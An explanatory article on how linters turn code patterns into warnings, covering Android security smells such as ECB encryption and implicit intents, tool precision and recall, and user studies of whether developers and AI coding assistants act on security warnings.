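# Linter warnings, developer behaviour and unsafe patterns in AI-written code

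## How a linter turns a code pattern into a warning

A linter is a program that examines source code without running it and reports the places that match a list of suspicious patterns. Each report is called a warning. Linters are the fast, simple kind of static analyser. Some warnings appear as coloured highlights while the programmer is typing, some as comments on a change that a colleague is about to review, and some in a long list covering a whole codebase. A warning doesn't change the program, so it has an effect only if someone reads it and acts on it. The value of a linter therefore depends on the behaviour of programmers as well as on the quality of its rules. When an AI system writes the code, it also depends on that system's behaviour.

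### Lint and code smells

The word "linter" comes from lint, a Bell Laboratories command. *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978) describes how it examined C programs for bugs, waste and constructions that would fail on other machines. The C compiler had to turn a program into something runnable quickly, whereas lint could take longer and compare several files with one another. Its first stage was a modified compiler that built a tree for each expression but, instead of producing machine code, wrote out a line for every use of a shared name. Sorting those lines grouped the records for each name, and a second, smaller program then checked them for contradictions.

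Many of the facts a linter needs are impossible to discover. For example, no program can determine in general whether another program will ever reach a given instruction, so lint approximated. To find variables used before they had a value, it checked only whether the first use came before the first assignment in the file. This check is quick to compute but wrongly flags some legal programs. Johnson accepted such errors as long as enough of the messages pointed to real bugs. If too few did, "the messages lose their credibility" and bury the important ones. He also let programmers silence lint with a comment such as `/* NOTREACHED */` at the relevant place in the code.

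Modern linters have far more rules than early ones, and most of these rules are not about outright errors. In *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the 1,551 rules of five popular Python linters. Rules about good practice made up 47% and rules about layout and naming another 25%, while rules about wrong syntax and contradictory logic together made up less than 10%.

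Programmers call much of what linter rules report a code smell. Kent Beck coined the term, and the 1999 book *Refactoring*, by Martin Fowler with Beck, made it popular. *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) cites Fowler's definition of a smell as a surface sign that usually goes with a deeper problem. Beck and Fowler's examples include duplicated code, long functions and global data. A bug is program behaviour that differs from what the author intended, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A smell doesn't prove that either is present, but a security smell suggests a possible vulnerability.

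### From a line of code to a message

Suppose an Android programmer wants an app to encrypt a user's notes before saving them. The programmer has heard that AES is the standard cipher, and writes:

```
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a longer message also needs a mode, which is a procedure for handling one block after another. This line doesn't specify a mode. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) reports that Java and Android both default to electronic codebook (ECB) mode in that case. ECB is unsafe because identical blocks of text always become identical encrypted blocks, so anyone who obtains the encrypted data can see where the original repeats.

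The line compiles, the app encrypts and decrypts correctly, and every ordinary test passes. The line may still leak information, depending on the data, so it is a security smell. If every message is unique and shorter than one block, ECB has no repetition to reveal, though Egele and colleagues recommend a safer mode even then. They analysed 11,748 Android apps from 2012 that used cryptographic functions and found that 7,656 used ECB. In 5,656 of those, the developer had named only the cipher and got ECB by default.

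Android Lint, which Google first released in 2011 and named after the Bell Laboratories tool, has a rule for this. The linter begins by parsing the file, turning the text into a syntax tree that records how the parts of the program fit together. Simplified, the tree for the line above looks like this:

```
variable: cipher
└── method call: getInstance
    ├── called on: Cipher
    └── argument: the text "AES"
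```

Once the code is a tree, spacing and punctuation no longer matter. Android's two main languages, Java and Kotlin, produce the same kind of tree, so one rule works for both. Google's *Writing a Lint Check* explains how a rule works on the tree, using a rule about alarm clocks as its example, and a cipher rule can follow the same steps. The rule registers the method name `getInstance`, and the linter runs the rule at every call with that name. Many other classes have a method called `getInstance`, so the rule next checks that this one belongs to `Cipher`. Then it works out the value of the argument. Here the value is written in the call, but the linter can also look up a constant defined elsewhere. If the argument specifies ECB, or no mode, the rule creates a warning, which consists of an identifier, a message and the location of the code to highlight. The warning may include a quick fix,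 which is a change the programmer can apply with one action.

The editor highlights the code in yellow (red is for errors) and shows a message that ECB is insecure and that Android uses it when the code doesn't set a mode. When the linter runs as part of a build, the same warning appears as a line of text with a file name and line number.

The programmer can now fix the code, ignore the warning or suppress it. Ignoring it takes no effort, but the highlight stays. Fixing the code takes more than swapping one word. Google advises developers on its app store to use a mode called GCM. Another common choice is CBC, which mixes each block with the encrypted block before it. Both need a fresh starting value for each message, which is easy to get wrong. Egele and colleagues traced two years of changes to an open-source password manager. Its developer began with ECB, moved to CBC with a starting value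 fixed in the code, and later generated the values at random, but with a generator not meant for cryptography. A linter whose only cipher rule concerned ECB would have given no warning after the move to CBC.

The programmer can suppress the warning by adding an annotation to the code, and the editor can insert this annotation automatically. A project can also record its existing warnings in a baseline file so that they stop appearing. The Android Open Source Project's *Correctness checks* offers its library developers this option for false positives and for problems they cannot fix mid-release. Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, tells its developers to fix the problem by default and, failing that, to suppress the warning locally.

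Suppressing a warning is sometimes right, because a linter can flag a pattern that causes no problem, which is called a false positive. For example, the official guide from Android Developers contains the call `Cipher.getInstance("RSA/ECB/OAEPPadding")`. Android Studio, the standard editor for Android apps, has shown programmers the ECB warning on strings of this form. But RSA is a different kind of cipher and handles a single block here, so the "ECB" in the string has no effect.

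### Matching a pattern and following a value

Semgrep, a popular pattern-matching analyser, has an even simpler rule, *java.lang.security.audit.crypto.use-of-aes-ecb.use-of-aes-ecb*. Its core is one line that matches any `getInstance` call whose argument contains `AES/ECB`. It would miss the example above, which doesn't contain that text. Based on the 2012 figures, a rule that looks only for an explicit "ECB" would have caught at most 2,000 of the 7,656 apps that used ECB, about 26%.

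A pattern also fails when the argument is a variable:

```
String mode = chooseMode();
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance(mode);
```

The tree for the second line contains only the name `mode`. To find out what it stands for, an analyser needs data-flow analysis, which follows a value through the program. CryptoLint, Egele and colleagues' tool, starts at the call and works backwards through the compiled app. It keeps a list of values it still has to trace, at first just `mode`. When it reaches an instruction that sets a listed value to a constant, it removes that value from the list. If the instruction computed the value from others, it replaces the value with those. The search continues into other methods and succeeds when the list is empty, because every part of the string is then known. CryptoLint finished analysing 11,748 apps, but it timed out on another 2,614 after 30 minutes each and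 ran out of memory on 765.

Data-flow analysis can also run forwards. *Data flow analysis*, an introduction from the C compiler project Clang, describes how an analyser keeps a set of possible values for each variable. If one branch sets `x` to 44 and the other sets it to 5, the set is {44, 5} after the branches rejoin. If one branch sets `x` to a value the analyser cannot determine, `x` could be anything after they rejoin.

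A linter can't determine a cipher name that the app reads from a settings file, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to report such code. Error Prone, a Google checker for Java, flags every cipher string that a program builds at runtime, because the string might specify ECB mode. Google's *Data Flow Analyzer*, a guide for people who write Android Lint rules, is more cautious about raising warnings. It describes a helper that follows a value within one method. If the method returns the value, passes it on or stores it in a field, its basic advice is to report nothing rather than risk a false positive, though a rule can track the value further in some cases.

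### Precision and recall

Two ratios describe what each choice costs. Let TP be the number of flagged places that really have the problem, FP the number of flagged places that do not, and FN the number of places with the problem that the linter missed. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Suppose a codebase has 40 unsafe encryption calls. A linter flags 50 places, 30 of them unsafe, so its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. Its makers then extend the rule to flag unknown strings as well, and it flags 95 places, 38 of them unsafe. Recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 40%. The team finds 8 more problems but has 37 more false positives to read through.

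Johnson observed that users reported a wrong complaint from lint immediately but usually never noticed a bug it had missed. Recall is therefore harder to measure, because someone has to find the missed cases by other means. Engineers at Google write that researchers traditionally tried to reduce misses, but in practice whether developers use a tool often depends on a low rate of false positives. They make an exception for analyses that look for critical security problems, where reviewers may tolerate more false positives.

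### When the warning arrives

A just-in-time warning appears in the editor while the programmer still has the cipher call in mind, so the analysis has to be fast. Google puts the limit for analysis in an editor at about one second, and ideally a tenth of that. In tests by Yang and colleagues on 1,000 projects, the fastest linter, Ruff, typically finished within a second, while Pylint with every rule switched on could take more than 1,000 seconds. Running in the editor also limits what a rule can examine. Android Lint has access only to the current file as the programmer types, so a rule that has to compare code with other kinds of file may not run until later.

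Review-time warnings appear when a programmer submits a change for a colleague to check. The programmer is already waiting for the review, so the analysis can take minutes. It also covers the finished change, which matters for some rules. For example, a check for unused functions gives false warnings when the programmer has written a function but not yet the code that calls it. The reviewer also sees the warnings, so a programmer who wants to ignore one has to convince the reviewer.

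A batch warning is one entry in a list for the whole codebase. People ran the original lint to get such a list. Security teams like these lists because they show every instance of a problem at once. But most entries concern code nobody is working on, and changing code that runs well can break it, so Google mostly shows warnings on new or edited lines and reserves warnings on older code for serious problems.

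Several things must happen before a warning about ECB leads to safer code. The linter must *detect* the call, and the warning must be *delivered* to someone who can change it. That person must then *notice* the warning. Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues report in *A Stitch in Time* that none of the three developers they observed in an early trial of their editor plug-in, FixDroid, noticed the highlighted code. The developer must also *believe* the warning. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. Next, the developer must *fix* the code with a change that removes the weakness and not just the highlight. Finally, the developer may *remember* the lesson and write the next cipher call safely without a warning.

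If 80% of cases make it through each of the first five steps, only about a third of the unsafe calls end up fixed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An experiment that measures only one step, such as whether people fix a warning that a researcher has pointed out to them, can therefore find a much higher fix rate than a count of fixes in ordinary projects.

### When a model writes the code

An AI coding assistant is a tool, built on a language model, that suggests or rewrites code at a programmer's request. A coding agent also edits files, runs commands and submits changes with limited step-by-step direction. Detection works as before, because the linter builds the same tree from `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` whoever wrote it, but the later steps change. A model can't use a yellow highlight, so the surrounding software has to run the linter and put the text of the warning into the model's input. The model is then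 unlikely to miss the warning the way a programmer can miss a highlight. Trust in warnings becomes a different problem, because a model may also act on a warning that is wrong for the task and break a working program. Fixing the code takes people much less time.

The biggest difference when a model writes the code is that a warning it receives during one task does not by itself alter the model. The next task starts without the warning unless someone has stored the lesson where the tool will load it again. The programmer responsible for the app would once have had to find out what ECB was to get rid of the highlight, but may now see only the finished change.

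## Security smells as Android Lint rules, and how often they are right

The ECB rule covers a single method call. In *Security Code Smells in Android ICC*, Gadient, Ghafari and colleagues (2018) tried to cover a whole area of Android programming, the way apps exchange messages. They collected known weaknesses in this area and wrote a lint rule for each, then counted how often the rules raised warnings on real apps and how often those warnings pointed to a vulnerability.

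ICC stands for inter-component communication. Android runs each app in isolation, so apps communicate by sending messages called intents. An explicit intent names the component that should receive it, such as a screen in a specific app. An implicit intent names only an action, and Android picks a receiver from the installed apps registered for that action. A malicious app can register too, and may then read or alter the intent's data.

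### From research papers to lint rules

The group had already tried a broader, cruder version in *Security Smells in Android* (Ghafari, Gadient and Nierstrasz, 2017), which drew 28 smells from the research literature, ranging from weak cryptography to leftover debugging settings. They wrote text patterns for ten of the smells and ran these on about 46,000 apps from Google's store. Only 9% of the apps had none of the ten smells, and more than half had at least three. Under 1% still had debugging switched on, which the researchers believe is mainly because the store had stopped accepting such apps.

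For the 2018 study the group examined 430 publications and kept 53. For each weakness they recorded the issue, its consequences, the symptom in the code, a way to detect it, the limits of that detection and a remedy. Researchers who had described the attacks had often left out the remedy, so the group also consulted Android's documentation and outside experts. The result was twelve rules:

| Smell | What triggers a warning |
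|---|---|
| Persisted Dynamic Permission | The app grants another app access to data and never revokes any such grant |
| Custom Scheme Channel | The app registers its own link prefix, such as `myapp://` |
| Incorrect Protection Level | A custom permission has no declared protection level |
| Unauthorized Intent | The app sends an implicit intent without requiring a permission |
| Sticky Broadcast | The app sends a message that stays available and that other apps can alter |
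| Slack WebViewClient | A web page viewer inside the app opens any address |
| Broken Service Permission | A background service may check its own permissions instead of the caller's |
| Insecure Path Permission | The app protects a data path but compares paths with a method that treats `//` as `/` |
| Broken Path Permission Precedence | The app relies on path permissions, which a bug in Android can override |
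| Unprotected Broadcast Receiver | The app registers to receive messages without requiring a permission |
| Implicit Pending Intent | The app creates a pending intent that names no receiver |
| Common Task Affinity | The setting that groups an app's screens is not empty |

To add a rule to Android Lint, a programmer writes a class called a detector. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks from Natural Language?* that a detector declares one or more issues, each with an identifier, a message, a severity and a category. It also implements a scanner for the kind of file it reads. One scanner reads Java and Kotlin code, and another reads XML files such as the manifest, where an app declares its components and permissions. Their example is a built-in rule about `SecureRandom`, Java's generator of unpredictable numbers, whose output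 becomes predictable if the programmer gives it a fixed starting value, or seed. The rule's detector follows the same steps as the cipher rule, but looks for calls to `setSeed` with a constant seed.

Gadient and colleagues' detectors averaged 115 lines. The Sticky Broadcast rule scans both the code for a method call and the manifest for a permission. Developers could copy the rules into Android Lint's folder, and a preview version of Android Studio then ran them during programming. Each warning included an explanation of the smell, a suggested remedy and links to further reading.

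### Two rules in detail

A pending intent is an intent that an app prepares for later use. Whoever sends it acts with the identity and permissions of the app that created it, even if that app is no longer running. In a notes app of that period, the code might look like this:

```
Intent open = new Intent("com.example.OPEN_NOTE");
PendingIntent later = PendingIntent.getActivity(context, 0, open, 0);
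```

The first line gives an action but no receiver. A malicious app can intercept the pending intent, tamper with its data and use it with the notes app's permissions. The *Implicit Pending Intent* rule looks for `getActivity` and three similar methods, and warns if the intent names no target component. Naming one, for example with `new Intent(context, NoteActivity.class)`, fixes the problem. The 2018 rule did not yet handle arrays of pending intents.

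*Persisted Dynamic Permission* occurs when an app gives another app temporary access to data and never revokes it. An app can let another app read a file by calling `grantUriPermission`, and should call `revokeUriPermission` once the other app no longer needs the file. If the developer forgets, the other app keeps its access to data that may be sensitive. The rule warns only when an app contains a grant but no revocation anywhere, so an app with ten grants and one revocation gets no warning. Developers can also avoid the problem by putting the data in the intent instead of granting access.

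In *Developer Tool Support for Security Code Smells*, Briner (2021), a student at Bern, later tried to refine both rules and add quick fixes. One rule counts grants and revocations separately for each data address and warns if there are more grants. But the editor checks only the current file, so the warning may be false if the revocation is in another file. For pending intents, the plug-in traces where the intent came from. If it hasn't found the origin after ten steps, it stops to keep the editor responsive and treats the intent as implicit.

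The quick fixes also leave work for the developer. The pending-intent fix inserts an explicit intent with blank arguments. The permission fix inserts a method that revokes the grant, which the developer still has to call at the right moment. Since the plug-in only counts grants and revocations, inserting the method should make the highlight disappear even if nothing calls it. Briner tried the plug-in on 25 apps and some from the earlier study. The thesis gives the share of smells the plug-in could fix as over 91% in the abstract and 77% in the introduction. Neither figure measures how many fixes developers would accept.

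### Warnings on 732 apps

Gadient and colleagues collected 3,471 open-source apps, managed to build 1,487 of them and kept the latest release of each project, which left 732. The Common Task Affinity smell appeared in 99% of those apps. Android groups screens into tasks, and apps with the same task affinity can place screens on top of each other's. A malicious app could use this to show a fake button over a real screen. Android's default setting doesn't prevent this, so the rule flags almost every app whose developer hasn't changed the setting. The warning therefore does little to identify which apps are most at risk. The researchers suggested that Android change the default, which would protect apps without requiring developers to read a warning.

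The next most common smell, Unauthorized Intent, appeared in 11% of apps. Fewer than 10% of apps had more than two kinds of smell, and no app had either of the two smells about data paths. Nearly every app had Common Task Affinity, so an app with two kinds of smell usually had that one and one other.

Projects with a single contributor had 1.26 kinds of smell on average, while those with more than forty had 2.75. The researchers conclude that only small teams consistently avoid most smells. But larger teams had larger apps, which have more places for a smell to occur, so the comparison doesn't show that small teams program more carefully.

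Only 33 of the 732 projects (4%) released updates that resolved or introduced any of these issues. Many of the updates added features, such as sharing data with other apps, and this was the main source of new smells. The developers had not seen the new warnings, so the 4% is a baseline for ordinary maintenance, which seems to rarely remove these smells.

### How many warnings point to a vulnerability

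Two developers then examined the 100 apps with the most smells, about 14% of the total. One was a senior developer who co-wrote the paper and had more than five years of experience in developing and securing mobile apps. The other was a junior developer from outside the group. Both received an introduction to Android security and an explanation of every smell.

In the first check, most of the rules reliably found the patterns they were meant to find. The reviewers also looked at 7,241 places that the rules had not flagged and found a missed smell in about 1.7% of them, or roughly 120. That share is low, but it isn't the miss rate, which is the share of all smells present that the rules missed.

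A correctly detected smell can still be harmless. The senior developer rated 5.3% of the smells as critical, such as code that sends a user's password over the network in plain text. Another 38.5% were "uncertain", meaning that a risk might exist but was hard to check by hand or depended on other conditions. Gadient and colleagues add the two figures and write that about 43.8% of the smells "in fact represent vulnerabilities", but the smells rated uncertain may not be vulnerabilities.

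A developer with 100 such warnings would find about 5 critical problems, 39 possible ones and 56 that pose no threat. At five minutes per warning, reading them all would take more than eight hours, or about an hour and a half for each critical problem. The warnings might be right less often in an ordinary app, because the reviewers looked only at the apps with the most smells and were told to treat all user data as sensitive.

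Unauthorized Intent accounted for 77% of the false alarms, or about 43 of the 56. Unprotected Broadcast Receiver and Implicit Pending Intent together accounted for more than 72% of the critical problems, or about 4 of the 5. A team that switched off the Unauthorized Intent rule would have far fewer warnings to read and would miss at most one or two of the five critical problems.

For Implicit Pending Intent, the junior developer often judged an intent to be secure because it had an action, although naming an action without a receiver is what makes an intent implicit. The senior developer saw a potential risk in these cases, and the researchers consider that judgement more accurate. So a developer may dismiss a correct warning even after just having the smell explained.

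The earlier study, by Ghafari and colleagues, had more favourable results. They inspected 20 apps for each smell they checked, 160 in all, and agreed with their tool every time on six smells. Agreement fell to 60% for a smell about sending private data in the headers of web requests, because the tool could not determine whether the data was private. These percentages weight each smell equally, whereas the 43.8% pools all warnings, so one noisy rule lowers it. In both studies, the researchers judged the output of their own tool.

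The 2018 tool gives just-in-time warnings, which Gadient and colleagues argue are easier to act on and help developers learn from their mistakes. They did not test whether developers respond to the warnings, and left a trial in a development session to future work. Nguyen and colleagues had already run such an experiment with FixDroid.

### What the rules miss

When an app opens an encrypted connection, it should check that the server is the one it meant to reach. An app can supply its own check, called a `HostnameVerifier`, whose `verify` method returns true to accept the server. Some developers accept every server just to get the connection working:

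```
public boolean verify(String host, SSLSession session) {
    return true;
}
```

An attacker who intercepts the connection can then impersonate the server. Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2017 that Android Lint caught a verifier that simply returned true, but missed a slightly more complex one because its data-flow analysis was too limited. A small amount of indirection is enough to defeat a rule that searches for the text `return true`:

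```
public boolean verify(String host, SSLSession session) {
    boolean accepted = true;
    return accepted;
}
```

The two methods are equally unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues worried that flagging one form of a problem and not another would confuse developers. A developer who has seen a warning about the first method may reasonably assume that the second is safe if the tool doesn't flag it. Rules can also flag secure code, as the text patterns of Ghafari and colleagues did with some custom certificate checks.

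Writing a rule that covers every form of a problem is still hard. Fakorede and colleagues had four language models recreate 113 existing Android Lint rules from short descriptions, then ran the original rules' tests on the results. Given error messages and documentation, the best model produced versions that passed for 85% of the rules within five attempts. Of the generated rules that compiled but failed their tests, 87% missed cases they should have flagged. The tests were stricter about missing warnings than about extra ones, so some false positives may have gone unnoticed.

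### Accuracy of current tools on human-written code

Python tools show the same trade-off between missed problems and false warnings. *PyFlow* (2026) presents a new analyser and compares it with eight existing ones on 108 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 62 open-source projects. Each tool examined the vulnerable version of the code and, for 98 of the vulnerabilities, the repaired version. A warning of the right type in the right method counted as a hit, and a warning on the repaired version counted as a false positive. Five of the nine tools performed as follows:

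| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Patterns in the syntax tree | 60.0% | 27.8% |
| Semgrep | Mostly patterns | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| CodeQL | Data flow across functions | 72.3% | 31.8% |
| Snyk | Patterns, data flow and AI | 80.0% | 11.9% |
| PyFlow | Data flow across functions | 71.2% | 48.1% |

Bandit, a popular security linter, found 30 of the 108 vulnerabilities. None of the existing tools found more than 41% of them. PyFlow found almost half, but failed to finish within ten minutes on 45 of the 206 program versions, so it would be hard to run while someone types. The tools had done much better on short artificial programs. Snyk's recall, for example, was 70.5% on those and 11.9% on real projects.

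The precision figures probably flatter the tools as well, because the benchmark contains about as many vulnerable versions as repaired ones. In ordinary code, vulnerable places are rare. Let *p* be the share of places that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, which is the share of safe places that the tool leaves unflagged. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-s)(1-p)}$$

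*SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) tested Bandit, Semgrep and two other tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 82 Python packages. The best recall was 59.66% and the best specificity 95.87%. If one tool achieved both, and 100 of 10,000 places in a codebase were vulnerable, it would flag about 60 of the vulnerable places and 409 of the safe ones, so about 13% of its warnings would be correct. Marquer and colleagues' own analyser found all 108 vulnerabilities with one false positive, but they had also assembled the dataset and written the definitions of what to look for.

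Warnings from general-purpose linters can be correct and still unwanted. Yang and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they recorded which rules popular Python projects switch off. Of the 1,135 projects that used Ruff, 34.5% had disabled its rule against long lines. Even if the rule measures line length perfectly, its warnings don't help a team that doesn't mind long lines.

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java Vulnerabilities*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) investigated in detail why security warnings for Java code turn out to be false. They ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of 110 projects and focused on the ten rules that produced the most false positives, so their results don't give an overall false-positive rate. These rules raised 19,456 warnings that did not match the known vulnerabilities, or about 117 per version. One rule,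 which flags user input that reaches log files, produced 60% of them. The ten rules detected only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they should have covered.

The researchers read 500 of the false positives, 50 from each rule. In 36.6% of cases, the program already checked or cleaned the data, or some other constraint made the problem impossible. Another 29.4% concerned code that attackers could not normally reach, such as tests and offline tools. In 27.6%, CodeQL's assumptions about who could control the data or see the output were wrong. For example, it warned that a web request to Apache Kylin, a data analysis system, could influence a file path. It could, but only an administrator could make that request, so whether the warning mattered depended on how far the project trusts its administrators.

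Sajadi and colleagues then added exceptions to the rules for the patterns they had found. The exceptions removed 81.8% of the 500 false positives they had studied, but only 15.8% of the reports in the full dataset, because many were specific to a particular project. They also removed 7 of 56 correct reports. The researchers next asked two coding agents to adapt the rules to 50 new false positives. The agents succeeded on 56% and 62% of the tasks when they had the researchers' exceptions as templates, and on 28% without them.

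## Experiments that warn programmers while they write code

Researchers have tested whether programmers act on warnings by giving people small programming tasks, showing warnings to only some of them and comparing the resulting code. Most found that the warnings helped, though all the experiments were small.

### FixDroid against ordinary lint

Nguyen and colleagues built FixDroid because they thought Android Lint's highlighting was too faint and its warnings gave too little help with repairs. FixDroid checks for 13 mistakes, such as ECB encryption, fixed encryption keys and unencrypted web connections. Because developers in the early trial missed the highlighted code, the researchers added a warning icon beside the line. Hovering over the icon shows an explanation, and clicking it applies a quick fix, which FixDroid offers for eight of the 13 mistakes. In the notes app, the quick fix would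 change `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` to `Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding")`.

Nine professional developers then tried the new version. All nine said they noticed the icon, but only three said they noticed the highlighting. All nine read the warning messages, but eight still wrote insecure encryption code. FixDroid did not yet have a quick fix for the encryption task, so the researchers added one before the main experiment.

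In that experiment, 39 people wrote the missing code for three tasks in a simple Android app: connecting to a server, encrypting text and looking up a user's age in a database. Each task came with a test that showed whether the code worked, but not whether it was secure. The connection was secure if it used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. The encryption needed a sound cipher, mode, key and starting value. The database query had to keep the user's input separate from the command, because otherwise an attacker could type in text that changes the command, an attack called SQL injection.

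Android Lint ran in both groups. One group also had FixDroid's icons, messages and quick fixes, while in the other group the plug-in only recorded what people did. The experiment therefore compared ordinary lint with more visible warnings that came with quick fixes.

In the encryption and connection tasks, people with FixDroid were more than twice as likely to write secure code as people without it. FixDroid made little difference in the database task, although it had both a warning and a quick fix for SQL injection. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why. FixDroid had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

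The researchers summarised the effect across all three tasks as an odds ratio of 19.55. If *p* is the probability of writing secure code, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds with FixDroid}}{\text{odds without FixDroid}}$$

The odds ratio of 19.55 means that FixDroid multiplied the odds of secure code, not the probability, by an estimated factor of about 20. If a programmer has a 30% chance of writing secure code without FixDroid, the odds are about 0.43, and multiplying them by 19.55 gives odds of 8.4, or a probability of 89%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.42 to 157.84, so the probability with FixDroid could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 99%. The experiment is good evidence that FixDroid helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

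The published group sizes for the FixDroid experiment are inconsistent. A table of participants' backgrounds seems to show 13 people with FixDroid and 26 without, but the text gives 19 for the FixDroid group. Another table lists 22 and 35 completed surveys, some from people who wrote no code. The correct sizes are almost certainly 19 and 20. If ages were recorded in whole years, the average ages in the background table, 25.32 and 27.45, are possible for groups of 19 and 20 but not for groups of 13 and 26. The same table counts people with a security background (7 and 12) and without one (6 and 14). If someone swapped the rows and columns, the groups would be 7 + 12 = 19 and 6 + 14 = 20.

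The researchers emailed 210,854 developers with apps on Google's store, and 16 of them completed the study, or about one in 13,000. They also paid 24 students €25 each to take part. That makes 40 participants, but the analysis includes only 39. The first emails did not mention security, but many developers wanted to know what the plug-in did before installing it, so later emails explained this. Some participants therefore knew that the study was about secure code.

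Of the 64 people who started with FixDroid, 33 (52%) gave up without completing a task, compared with 55 of 82 (67%) in the other group. A difference in skill between the people who stayed in each group could explain part of the difference in security. Assignment also wasn't purely random, because the server tried to keep the number of valid participants in each group equal.

### A warning built into a Python library

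In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues put the warning in the cryptography library. They modified PyCrypto, a popular Python library whose documentation described an outdated cipher, DES, as secure. When a program requests a weak cipher or mode, the modified library prints a warning in the console. The warning shows the problem in red, identifies the file and line that made the request, and explains the possible consequences. It also includes replacement code, instructions for switching the warning off and links to further reading.

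This warning appears when the programmer runs the code, slightly later than a highlight in the editor would. By then the library has the actual value of a variable such as `mode`, so it doesn't need data-flow analysis to work it out. The researchers argue that false positives can't occur, because the program has actually requested the weak setting. However, the library can't warn about code that nobody has run.

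The researchers advertised in forums and invited 38,533 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub. They got 53 valid participants, who averaged almost 16 years' experience in software development. Each had to create and store an encryption key and then encrypt some text. Those with the ordinary library produced secure solutions 26.9% of the time, compared with 50.7% for those with the modified one.

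The clearest evidence comes from the code that triggered a warning. Programmers made their code secure after 8 of the 11 warnings they received, which gives the headline figure of 73%. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions contained mistakes that would have triggered a warning, and programmers corrected only one of them. The difference is statistically significant, but with only 11 warnings, a 95% confidence interval for the fix rate runs from about 39% to 94%.

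People using the modified library also dropped out of this experiment more often (90 out of 115) than people using the ordinary one (34 out of 62). The warnings probably didn't cause this, because only five of the 90 had seen one. If all five are counted as failures, the fix rate falls to 8 out of 16, still far above the rate without warnings.

In three of the eight successful cases, the programmer used the code from the warning. In the other five, the programmer switched to CBC mode instead of CTR, the recommended mode. Two of those who switched to CBC in the encryption task seemed to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. In the three unsuccessful cases, two programmers ignored the warning and one tried to suppress it.

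The modified library had warnings for only 24 of the 44 insecure solutions that Gorski and colleagues counted across both groups. It didn't warn about a predictable starting value, for example, or about anything to do with RSA. If programmers fixed 73% of the 24 covered cases, about 40% of all 44 would become secure. Most people who saw a warning acted on it, so extending the warnings to more mistakes might have helped more than rewording them.

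### The effect of showing warnings sooner

FixDroid differed from Android Lint in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. *Just-in-Time Static Analysis* (Nguyen Quang Do et al., 2017) came closer to testing timing alone. It presents Cheetah, a plug-in that looks for paths through which sensitive data can leak out of an Android app. A conventional analysis examines the whole program before it shows any results. Cheetah starts with the method the programmer is working on and gradually widens its search to the rest of the project, showing leaks as it finds them. The first result typically appears within a second and the last after eight or nine seconds.

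The researchers asked 18 people, half of them professional developers, to remove duplicated code from a cookbook app while keeping data leaks to a minimum. They had planted leaks near the duplicates, so the app contained 106 leaks. Each person worked for ten minutes with Cheetah and ten minutes with a batch tool. The two tools looked almost the same, but the batch tool ran only when the programmer pressed a button, and it locked the editor until it finished.

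People fixed leaks faster with Cheetah than with the batch tool, taking a median of 33.5 seconds per leak compared with 63 in the first task, and 24.5 compared with 54.5 in the second. They also fixed more leaks with Cheetah, a median of 4 compared with 2 or 3, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31).

Even the difference in speed may not be entirely due to timing. The leaks that Cheetah shows first usually involve short paths through the code, so they are easier to understand. In the researchers' tests on other apps, the earliest leaks typically passed through no more than 12 statements, while later ones often passed through about 25. One participant fixed every leak Cheetah showed but skipped most of the batch tool's first warnings because the paths were too long. The time per repair also excludes time spent understanding the code.

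Before Cheetah, Xie and colleagues had built ASIDE, a plug-in that reminds Java programmers about secure practices as they work. According to Nguyen Quang Do and colleagues, ASIDE stays fast by analysing only recent changes. Cheetah reanalyses the whole project each time but starts with the part the programmer is most likely to care about.

### Up2Dep in developers' own projects

All of these tasks used code that the researchers had supplied, whereas *Up2Dep* (Nguyen, Derr and colleagues, 2020) studied developers working on their own projects. Up2Dep is an Android Studio plug-in that warns about outdated libraries, some of which have known vulnerabilities. Android Lint already pointed out newer versions, but developers often avoid updating because they fear breaking their app. Up2Dep compares the functions an app uses with those in each version of the library, and suggests the latest version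 that still has all of them.

Over 81 days, 56 developers used the plug-in, and 30 of them applied 116 quick fixes in 34 projects. The researchers describe all 116 as fixed dependencies, but only 84 changed a library's version. The other 32 only showed where the app used a library. Eight of the 116 involved libraries with security problems, including four copies of a networking library with a flaw that let attackers intercept connections.

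These developers were making decisions about apps they cared about, so the evidence is more realistic than results from a laboratory task. But they all had the plug-in, so there is no way to know how many of the updates they would have made without it. The researchers also did not record ignored warnings, because they thought developers would find that intrusive. Without a count of ignored warnings, no one can calculate a fix rate.

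Developers marked four of Up2Dep's quick-fix updates as incorrect, and the researchers traced the likely cause to libraries that depend on other libraries. Two versions of a library can offer the same functions but bring in different supporting code, so an app that relies on the old supporting code may break after an update. Up2Dep later began checking for this.

### Explanations written by a language model

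The researchers who built these tools wrote the warnings in advance. A language model can instead write an explanation for the particular piece of code. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a plug-in in which a conventional analyser finds the problem and the model only explains it.

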